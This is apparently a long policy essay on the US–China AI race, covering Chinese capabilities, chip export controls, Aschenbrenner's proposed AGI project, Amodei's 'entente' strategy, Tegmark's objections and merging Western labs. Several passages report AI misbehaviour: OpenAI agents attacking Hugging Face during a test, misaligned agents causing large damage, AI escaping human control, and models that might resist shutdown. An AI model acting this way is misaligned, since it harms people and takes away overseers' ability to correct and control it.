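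The distinction is helpful, but a country could still pursue "general AI" for its factories and end up with AGI, since, as Luong acknowledges, broadly capable AI might match people in some or all fields. Luong also leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because of a chip shortage. If the shortage is the reason, China's aims could change quickly once it has enough chips.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba as two that talk about trying to achieve it. The American race to AGI was also a race between companies, so it would be odd to count OpenAI's ambitions as evidence of an American race while ignoring DeepSeek's. Chinese AI companies also get state help, so Beijing could end up paying for much of an attempt at AGI that it never ordered. In November 2026, a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select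 committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that leading Chinese developers were surviving heavy losses with money from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Luong adds that some provinces have offered to halve cloud providers' electricity bills.

China does have something like a Manhattan Project for chips. It is trying to build nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home, an effort Chan described in almost the same phrase the Commission used. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 per cent. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that makers of the most advanced chips depend on, although commercial use is probably years away. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export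 controls.

When Beijing mobilized behind chipmaking, it set public targets, directed money to the companies and gave Huawei the job of coordinating them. Nobody has produced similar evidence of a national programme to reach AGI. Some of such a programme could be secret, but it would need an enormous number of chips, which China is short of, and its demand would be hard to hide from the companies competing for the same supply.

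### How far behind China is

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ calculations (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) | Luong |
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | At least $350 billion (four companies) | Under $40 billion (major cloud providers) | Luong |
| Spending by one large company | About $80 billion in 2025 (Microsoft) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) | Chan |
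| Score on the Artificial Analysis index, early 2026 | 47 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | 47 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5) | Luong |
| Price per million tokens of the same two models | $4.81 | $1.20 | Luong |

China is far behind the United States on inputs. Based on public figures, the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. Estimates of spending are less certain. Bank of America thought China's total for 2025 could be as high as $98 billion, well over twice the figure in the table, but even that would be less than a third of what four American companies spent.

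A national project could narrow the gap in computation by pooling China's chips. But even if that made China's largest run five times bigger, the top of Berg and Ho's range for an American project, it would still be about a seventh of the size of Grok 4's, and American runs have presumably grown since. (The calculation ignores chips that Chinese companies have smuggled in or rent abroad.)

The gap between finished models is much smaller. At the start of 2026, a cheap Chinese model matched a leading American one on one index. But an index can miss weaknesses, and Chan thought the best Chinese models were still at least several months behind, with American models clearly ahead overall in areas such as reasoning and long tasks.

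China has stayed close to the United States with much less computing power, partly because its developers have found ways to get more from each chip. For example, they design models that use only the relevant part of the network for each piece of text. They also copy stronger models through distillation, which involves collecting large numbers of a model's answers and training their own model on them. The two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models, and that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to get them. Chan agreed that such campaigns were serious, but thought that they could improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers were also producing real innovations.

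If the committees are right, China is following the United States closely more than racing to overtake it. A developer that learns from American models can stay a few months behind them but will struggle to get ahead, because it has nothing better to copy. Reaching AGI sooner wouldn't stop such a developer from following. The committees' foreword describes America as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap". Their recommendations include building American alternatives to cheap Chinese models, tracking where companies use Chinese models, and punishing the copying of American ones.

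The committees also claimed that China was no longer safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, especially hacking. They cited an American frontier developer's report that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Matching it would put Zhipu five months behind, so the example hardly contradicts the old estimate. The developer also had a commercial interest in the comparison, though a federal standards agency rated Zhipu's model the most capable at hacking of any model with public weights.

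A five-month-old model can now be more dangerous than a model of that age used to be. Anthropic could control who used Mythos Preview, but anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimated that removing its safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. That is a serious problem whether or not anyone in Beijing wants AGI.

According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relayed a CNBC story, the Commission's newest report, from 2026, also found that Huawei and Cambricon still trailed Nvidia in advanced chips and that the gap in computing power remained large, mainly because of American export controls. It found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips.

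On this evidence, Helberg's claim was too strong in 2024 and still unproven two years later. China wants to be a leading AI power, some of its companies want AGI, and its models are only months behind. That is enough to worry an American official who believes a few months could be decisive.

### Whether being first would be decisive

The Commission wrote in 2024 that whoever led in key technologies would tip the balance of power, especially where moving first brought an advantage. It never made the stronger claim that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule every rival. A country can live with a somewhat worse balance of power, as Britain did after the Second World War, but it would have much more reason to race if coming second meant taking orders from the winner.

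Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion to compress many years of military research into a very short time. His main example of what a technological lead can do was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but an American-led coalition destroyed much of it in a 100-hour ground war and lost fewer than 300 of its own people. The coalition had better sensors, guided bombs and early stealth aircraft, all of which an Iraqi officer could have understood. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leading country might be able to find its submarines, disable its launchers and shoot down any remaining missiles.

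The Gulf War shows that technology can win battles, but also that a victor may choose to do little with its advantage. President George H. W. Bush stopped the fighting with Saddam Hussein still in power. In 2003 another American-led force removed Saddam within weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents who had far worse weapons.

Most wars are limited in this way because governments seldom think their aims are worth using everything they have. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. In 1950 China, which had no atomic bomb, sent its army against American troops in Korea. The United States could have destroyed Chinese cities but decided not to, and China fought the American troops to a stalemate.

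This objection is stronger against the claim that an advantage automatically brings control than against the claim that it makes control possible. Truman held back partly because using atomic bombs would have killed so many people and might have started a wider war. A superintelligence might offer ways to disarm an enemy with few deaths, which a president would find much easier to approve. A rival also can't count on restraint, so Chinese planners would have to consider what America could do with superintelligence, just as Americans worry about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with it.

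Another objection is that technology spreads. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, partly because spies had given it the American design. AI has been spreading faster than that, as Zhipu's model shows. But how much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. On Aschenbrenner's estimates of half an order of magnitude a year at the normal pace and five during an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage in algorithms after five months would be:

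Normal pace: 0.5 × 5/12 ≈ 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6 times

Intelligence explosion: 5 × 5/12 ≈ 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 120 times

At the normal pace of AI progress, a country five months behind would have slightly worse AI and would hardly be at the leader's mercy. During an intelligence explosion, the leader's system could be very different from the follower's after the same five months. But the follower might have its own explosion five months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then. A spy who copied the model weights could also end that advantage overnight.

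The leader would also have to turn better AI into better weapons. A superhuman AI hacker would need no factory, but drones and missile defences do, and China has the advantage in manufacturing. The Commission warned in 2025 that in a war the United States would face an industrial base "far exceeding its capacity, efficiency, and adaptability". Unitree, a Chinese company, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Luong argues that Chinese factories improve their AI with production data that American developers can't easily get, and that controls on chips don't address this cycle. Even if an American superintelligence designed a better drone, the United States would still need factories to build millions of them, and China might build more drones with a slightly worse design.

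Aschenbrenner would say that superintelligence could also solve the manufacturing problem, with robots building factories full of more robots. That may be true, but it would take time, and the advantage has to last until the factories are running.

Rivals would also respond. A government that expected another country to be able to disarm it within a year wouldn't sit still. It could build more warheads, spread them out, put its forces on higher alert, sabotage the data centres or threaten to attack them. China has already shown that it responds to American pressure on technology. According to Chan, export controls slowed its AI developers but also set off the national effort to make its own chips, so they may eventually leave China less dependent on America than it was before. (Whether such responses would make the race self-defeating is a separate question.)

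A decisive advantage is possible if AI improves extremely fast after AGI, if much of its military value comes from software or from factories that the leader can build quickly, and if nobody steals the weights or attacks first. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no historical record can rule this out. But Aschenbrenner's case for racing needs most of these conditions to hold at once, and the speed of improvement matters most. Someone who expects progress after AGI to take a decade should expect AGI to be something like electricity or computers, which made countries stronger without letting the first adopters rule the others.

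### What the Commission and Congress did next

The Commission did not publicly repeat its call in 2025. It published ten key recommendations that November, and none of the nine unclassified ones is for an AGI programme. The other is classified, and the public text says only that it concerns advanced technology competition between the United States and China. That could mean AGI, but it could equally mean quantum computing or chips.

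The Commission treated quantum technology much as it had treated AGI the year before. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal, under which American quantum computers should outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. On AI, it mostly wanted tighter control of hardware. One proposal would have barred exporters from selling the most advanced chips abroad but let foreign customers rent them through the cloud, so that American officials could monitor users and cut off their access.

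The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November. By then Schriver had become chair and Kuiken vice chair. The report contained 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), whose headline highlighted AI, chips and data security. The chapter on AI is about China's attempt to control the whole supply chain "from Wafer to Weights", and another chapter covers how China collects and uses data. The chapter titles don't mention AGI, but the 30 recommendations may still include another request for a programme, an idea both Schriver and Kuiken had defended in public.

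Congress has done much less than the Commission wanted. Its main response on AGI was in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, which took effect in December 2025. In the act, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to examine how AI might develop toward AGI, what America's adversaries are doing, and how the Pentagon should adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist today. Its job is to study AGI and recommend policy, and it has no mandate to build anything or to direct a frontier developer.

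Congress did fund some related work in the budget law of July 2025, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and to begin work on self-improving AI models for science and engineering. Self-improvement is central to Aschenbrenner's forecast, but $150 million is about one eight-hundredth of the $122 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy at its peak.

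These measures are weak evidence about whether Congress accepted the Commission's argument. Some members may have doubted that AGI was near or that China was racing. Others may have accepted both claims but seen no need for the government to pay, since private companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The measures do show that Congress had become willing to direct the Pentagon by law to prepare for AGI, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner would have expected at an early stage.

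By late 2026 lawmakers were concentrating on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to put stricter export controls into the year-end defence bill. The push followed a report that American intelligence officials believed that a woman with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data-centre company that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the discovery of Chinese spies would give every member of Congress a strong opinion about AI security. In this case the immediate demand was for investigations and tighter export rules, which would leave companies in charge of building AI.

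The midterm elections that month gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but the new majority had not agreed on a response. Hakeem Jeffries, who was in line to become speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Many incoming chairs had promised to investigate the AI companies. Investigations could eventually lead to more public control of the companies, but they are a poor start for a programme that relies on giving those companies long contracts. The Pentagon's steering committee must send Congress its report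 on AGI by the end of January 2027, less than a month after the new majority takes office.

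## The entente: a lead held by democracies

At the end of 2026, members of both parties were pushing for tighter chip controls, which are also the main tool of the strategy Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of that essay is about medicine and prosperity, but a few paragraphs deal with the danger that dictators will get powerful AI first. Amodei's answer was for a coalition of democracies to hold the lead, which he called an "entente strategy".

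Amodei took the name "entente" from RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government on strategy since the 1940s. In a footnote, he credited it to a forthcoming RAND paper that he said laid out roughly the same plan. Readers couldn't see the paper yet, so they couldn't tell how much of the plan was RAND's, and later arguments have mostly been about Amodei's version.

An entente is an understanding between countries, usually looser than an alliance. The best-known one joined Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. This precedent is slightly worrying because many Germans believed the three countries were trying to encircle them. Britain and Russia reached their agreement in 1907, and Europe went to war seven years later.

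### The plan step by step

Amodei's coalition would do six things:

1. Secure the supply chain, so that its members can count on getting the chips they need.
2. Scale quickly, which means training larger and more capable models as fast as possible.
3. Block or delay rivals' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. Use the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
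5. Offer the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
6. Isolate the worst adversaries until they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

If this worked, he thought the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have no serious rival. He added that even a temporary lead could be enough, presumably because the coalition would use it to bring most of the world into the coalition.

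The plan needs a coalition because the United States doesn't control the AI chip supply chain alone. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the best AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. If the Netherlands let ASML sell those machines freely to China, an American ban on selling finished chips would matter less every year.

Offering AI in return for political support works only if outsiders can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. Indonesia, for example, has little reason to make political promises in return for American AI if it can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind. The coalition would have more to offer if chips were scarcer than models, since running AI for a whole country takes a lot of chips.

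The last step is the least clear, because Amodei didn't explain what a country would have to do to "give up competing with democracies". China's leaders might sign an arms treaty, but they would almost certainly refuse to hold free elections.

### Aschenbrenner's coalition and Amodei's

Amodei's plan requires democracies to form a coalition and hold a lead in AI, but it does not require them to merge AI developers or start a state project. Companies would own the models and decide what to train, while governments would control where the chips went and buy AI for their armed forces. This would not amount to a government AGI project, because no official could give orders to an unwilling chief executive. The plan is still compatible with such a project, since a coalition could also form around a single national laboratory.

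Aschenbrenner proposed a Quebec-style pact in which each ally would contribute to the Project. Britain had Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea had important parts of the chip supply chain, and the other NATO countries had industry. He also hoped the allies would act as a check on how America used superintelligence.

| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI | A government-led project | Private companies that work closely with governments |
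| What outsiders get | Peaceful uses, and a promise that nobody will use superintelligence to attack them | The benefits of powerful AI |
| What outsiders promise | Not to build their own superintelligence, and to accept safety rules | To support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy |
| What rivals are offered | Peaceful uses, and no interference in their affairs | The same benefits as everyone else, if they stop competing |

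The history of the original Quebec Agreement casts doubt on that check. On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and two years later Britain gave up the veto. An ally that contributes chips or researchers today might reasonably want a guarantee that is harder to cancel.

The plans differ most in what they require of outsiders. Vietnam could easily accept Aschenbrenner's terms, because it has no superintelligence programme to give up. Under Amodei's terms, its government might lose power. Autocrats are therefore less likely to accept Amodei's deal, but Aschenbrenner's could leave them free to use AI against their own citizens, which is one of the things Amodei most wants to prevent.

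Both men borrowed the idea of offering to share AI's benefits from Atoms for Peace, which had mixed results. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that used heavy water from the United States. AI supplied to run hospitals would probably be even easier to repurpose than a reactor.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Days after Amodei's essay appeared, Tegmark called the entente a delusion that would harm American security and everyone else's (*The Hopium Wars*, 2024).

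He started from the premise that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argued that much of what companies call alignment trains chatbots not to say bad things, which is like training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Future systems will also combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and he said research on controlling these combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thought a company with a good plan had no reason to hide it, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

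The next premise is that a race leaves too little time to solve the problem. Tegmark read "scaling quickly" as a polite term for racing to AGI. He thought that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety in order to win. His argument applies whether AGI takes three years or fifteen, as long as it arrives before the means to control it.

Finally, an AGI that nobody can control takes power away from its makers along with everyone else. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark called the race to build such an AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one succeeds. If he is right, it doesn't matter how much worse a Chinese superintelligence would be than an American one, because neither government would control it.

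The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape human control. But they think people can probably prevent it, and the argument against a race that is certain to kill everyone is different from the argument against one with a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Tegmark also defined AGI as AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and a system at that level might not be able to overpower its makers. One commenter thought that software that monitored an AI's every action could probably contain an AGI, though not a superintelligence. Tegmark's argument, like Aschenbrenner's, therefore depends on AI improving quickly after AGI.

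### Controllable tools instead

Tegmark's alternative was to go "full steam ahead" with what he called tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. He gave medical research, self-driving cars and better energy technology as examples. Governments would set safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that their products met them.

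These standards are numerical for dangerous products. By Tegmark's figures, a jet engine must have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of a meltdown per year. He wanted companies to provide similar guarantees before releasing an AGI. The rules would also cover its development, as they already do for research that might start a pandemic. He thought waiting another couple of decades would be worth it.

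Several readers who liked Tegmark's case against the entente were disappointed by his "tool AI" proposal. One wrote that if "tool AI" just means AI that people can control, the proposal amounts to building AI safely, with too little detail to act on. Another asked about o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, objecting that it was hard to see how anyone could calculate its risk to several decimal places, but that banning it would mean giving up the most promising line of research in the field. A further objection was that a perfectly obedient assistant could still help somebody write the code for an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that sensible standards would ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

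Another commenter thought enforcement would be even harder, because they expected better algorithms and hardware to bring dangerous AI within reach of small private data centres and eventually home computers, perhaps within ten years. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, as well as inspect one another's secret military sites. This is a serious problem for a ban lasting decades, but less so for a delay of a few years, while frontier training still needs enormous facilities.

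### Would China stop too?

Tegmark thought his plan could work without trust between Washington and Beijing. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want a Chinese company to build something that would overthrow it, and that the US government doesn't want an American company to do the same. Each would therefore ban uncontrollable AGI for its own sake, and then both would want to make other countries follow. Neither government saw things this way yet, which he blamed on wishful thinking and industry lobbying.

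One commenter objected that a government may accept some risk of losing control of AGI if it thinks the alternative is losing to its rival. It could also regulate consumer products strictly while secretly building AGI for its army. Self-interest would be enough only if both governments were nearly sure that AGI was uncontrollable and each knew that the other was sure too. The argument therefore still depends on how dangerous AGI is, which was the original point of disagreement.

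Another reply made the American choice depend on three things: how likely AI is to take over, how bad it would be if China built a controllable AGI first, and how likely China is to race if America doesn't. An American government that was confident China would race anyway might rationally race too, even at a high risk of disaster. Tegmark's post, in this commenter's view, hardly addressed the question of what China would do. (The reasoning also assumes that an American effort wouldn't make the disaster much more likely, which Tegmark would dispute.)

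The commenter who pressed Tegmark hardest mostly agreed with him, and thought America should avoid provoking a race and make a real effort to reach an agreement. But the commenter asked whether Tegmark would support an entente if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and didn't care about safety. Tegmark gave a weak answer, repeating that each country would hold back out of self-interest and naming no evidence that would change his mind. He could have said that racing would be pointless even then, since his premises imply that it would only change which country lost control first. But that answer depends on near-certainty that control will fail, and a president who was less certain would still have to decide what to do.

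Perhaps the most troubling reply was that warnings might encourage racing. Some people expect to be able to build a dangerous AI in a sealed laboratory, study it, and release it only when they know how to control it. They would want one before their enemies had it, and the more dangerous they thought it was, the more they would spend to get it. Only evidence that it would escape the laboratory would deter them.

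### Why people who fear AI disagreed

Another exchange under the post helps to explain why people who were equally worried about AI came down on different sides. A permanent dictatorship run by people is possible only if people keep control of AI, so:

chance of permanent dictatorship = chance of it if people keep control × chance that they keep control

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two people both think permanent dictatorship has a 50 per cent chance if humans stay in control of AI. The optimist about alignment puts the chance of humans staying in control at 90 per cent, and the pessimist puts it at 20 per cent. The optimist's overall estimates are therefore 45 per cent for dictatorship and 10 per cent for losing control, while the pessimist's are 10 per cent and 80 per cent. Although they agree about politics, the optimist will worry mainly about who wins the race and the pessimist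 mainly about the race itself.

Tegmark described the same split in a later post, writing that people in AI safety had increasingly divided into two camps. One camp, in his account, wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considered superintelligence inevitable and preferred that its own side build it. Tegmark is a critic of this camp, but his description fits Amodei's 2024 position fairly well.

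Some readers questioned Amodei's other claim, that an American lead would be good for the world. One asked for a serious argument that America would use AGI better than China, saying they had never seen one, and noted that the United States had been more willing to use force abroad. Another replied that voters could at least hold an American government to account, but worried about how long that would last. A president with sole control of a superintelligence might not have to care what voters thought. The entente doesn't remove this danger, and its only protection is that several countries would share the lead.

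### Chip controls as the main instrument

An AI company needs talented people, ideas, data, electricity and chips. Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. That is why Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

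In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment the following year. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed just inside the limits, and after a year the administration tightened the limits to cover those too. DeepSeek said it had trained the model behind R1 on one of these weaker types of chip.

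When R1 came close to the best American models in January 2025, many people decided that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered even more. He told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that training costs had been falling for years, and that people who hadn't followed the trend mistook another drop for a Chinese breakthrough. Developers normally spend such savings on better models. If everyone becomes more efficient, the developer with the most chips should still be ahead.

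The controls seem to have had an effect, but nobody knows how large. Anthropic has credited the democracies' lead in computing power to their own innovation and to the controls that protect it. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has lobbied for the controls, so its opinion isn't enough on its own. Chan, who has no such stake, also thought the controls had slowed Chinese developers, and the Commission reached a similar conclusion about the gap in chips. Even without the controls, though, American companies would have had more money and better chips, and no one can observe what China would have built.

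A rough calculation suggests that they have restricted China's computing power much more than its models. The 33-fold gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025 is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, it should put China about a year and a half behind:

log₁₀(33) ÷ 1 per year ≈ 1.5 years

Yet the best Chinese models seemed to be only months behind, apparently thanks to copying and more efficient methods.

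Chips may matter more after the model exists than before. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example of a country that has 100 million AI geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, intelligence and general science. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips would have only 10 million geniuses, enough for one of those jobs. So chip controls could preserve an important military advantage even if China copied every American model within months.

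The value of the controls also depends on timing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for powerful AI would very likely come within those years. He didn't think the controls could delay China for longer than that. They will have worked at the right time if powerful AI comes in 2028, but by 2038 China may have its own chip industry and no longer need what America sells.

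Some people in the industry want to sell China chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. Amodei compared this to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He thought China was determined to build its own chip industry whatever America did, so American sales would only help its AI developers in the meantime. His view has some support, since China created a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, long before the export controls. But a company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use worse chips from Huawei, so the controls gave Huawei customers whose money it can spend on catching up.

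### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei's later writing keeps the lead and the chip controls but gradually changes what the lead is for.

Anthropic called the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris a missed opportunity. Its statement said that democracies must stay ahead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to dominate the world militarily. Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. It also asked governments to require developers to be open about their safety plans and to help measure the risks. The statement leaves out the more ambitious half of the entente, in which the coalition isolates its adversaries until they accept its terms.

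*The Adolescence of Technology* came out in January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it Amodei ranked the actors that might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, but democracies with advanced AI came second, and he included AI companies such as his own. An army of drones might need only a few people to run it, so a democratic leader could turn it on citizens. He still wanted to arm democracies, but he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home and urged great caution about fully autonomous weapons. (Anthropic and the Pentagon were soon in open dispute over limits of this kind.)

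Amodei also argued that a balance of power wouldn't be enough. If America and China had equally good AI, neither could conquer the other, but the Chinese government could still use its AI to make revolt impossible. He thought a lead would let democracies contain such governments and limit the abuse. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called this a "shockingly simplistic" story of good democracies against bad autocracies, and said Amodei was helping to arm a reckless American president. Amodei had considered abuse by democracies, but his safeguards depend on laws and courts that the same president might ignore.

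Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and he saw no way to dissuade them. He thought a slight moderation was possible at most. Chip controls would hold the autocracies back for a few years, and democracies could "spend" some of that time on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had also hoped that America could use part of its lead in this way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the essay as good in many ways and consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but with major problems.

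By June, Amodei had worked out the coalition in more detail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another against AI attacks, coordinate their safety rules, and help one another through any employment crisis. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The Decoder headlined its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

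Amodei's views on domestic regulation changed more. Anthropic had previously focused on laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wanted compulsory tests for dangerous models and a government power to block or reverse their release, similar to aviation safety rules. He thought stricter measures might become necessary fairly soon if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

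In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier he had called any substantial slowdown untenable. He said he had changed his view because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he feared that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier developer. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

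The plan no longer included "scaling quickly", and it now included a deal with China on safety. It kept the condition that China must not take the lead, as well as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

These conditions matter a great deal, because slowing down uses up the lead. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose that American developers are a year away from such a level at their normal speed, and that Chinese developers are six months behind. If the Americans halve their speed, they will need two years. At full speed, the Chinese will need only a year and a half, and will get there six months earlier. To prevent this, the controls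 would have to slow China by at least a quarter:

1.5 years ÷ 0.75 = 2 years

The figures are made up, but any lead measured in months presents the same difficulty. Chinese developers might slow down without being forced to, because those that learn from American models would have less to copy. How much they would slow depends on how good their own research is, which nobody outside China knows very well.

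President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had been telling Washington much the same thing for two years, in more careful words. He could reply that he always wanted the lead partly so that some of it could be used to be careful, but that argument is much harder for a politician to remember than "don't fall behind China".

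Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought the danger of a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argued that Amodei hadn't shown how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count, and questioned whether America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Tegmark had raised a similar question two years earlier. By September 2026 Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark's view on this question, since he now thought that control needed more time than the race allowed. However, Tegmark wanted nobody to build AGI until its makers could prove it was safe, while Amodei wanted democracies to build it first, but more slowly.

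The Chinese reaction was hostile. Alberto quoted the state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubted that Beijing would negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". Falcucci recommended starting from what both sides stood to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear arms.

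More courtesy might help, but it wouldn't settle the conflict of interests. Amodei was asking China to slow down and to accept controls meant to keep it behind. Beijing might agree if it came to fear uncontrolled AI more than American power, or if Washington offered to relax the controls in return for limits that inspectors could check. But relaxing the controls would mean giving up the entente's main instrument, which Amodei wanted to keep.

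## One central project or several companies

Amodei would leave building AI to private companies, while Aschenbrenner expected those companies to merge into a government-led project. People who worried about AI safety disagreed about which arrangement would be less dangerous, even when they agreed that someone would build AGI soon.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. It covers how merging Western AGI projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Forethought found it very unclear whether a merger would do more good than harm, but tentatively guessed that it would do more harm because it would concentrate too much power.

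### Racing at home and with China

If the American developers merged, OpenAI would no longer have to worry about Anthropic overtaking it during three months of safety tests. Forethought accepts this advantage but thinks it may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and the government could regulate separate companies to stop them from cutting corners on safety.

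Competition can also make companies more careful. It gives them a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. But customers can't easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down, so competition probably improves ordinary reliability more than it reduces the danger of losing control.

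*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes restrain a race within one country but is much harder to use between countries. The US government can regulate both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Alibaba. A merger's effect on the race with China therefore matters more than its effect on the domestic race, and is also harder to predict.

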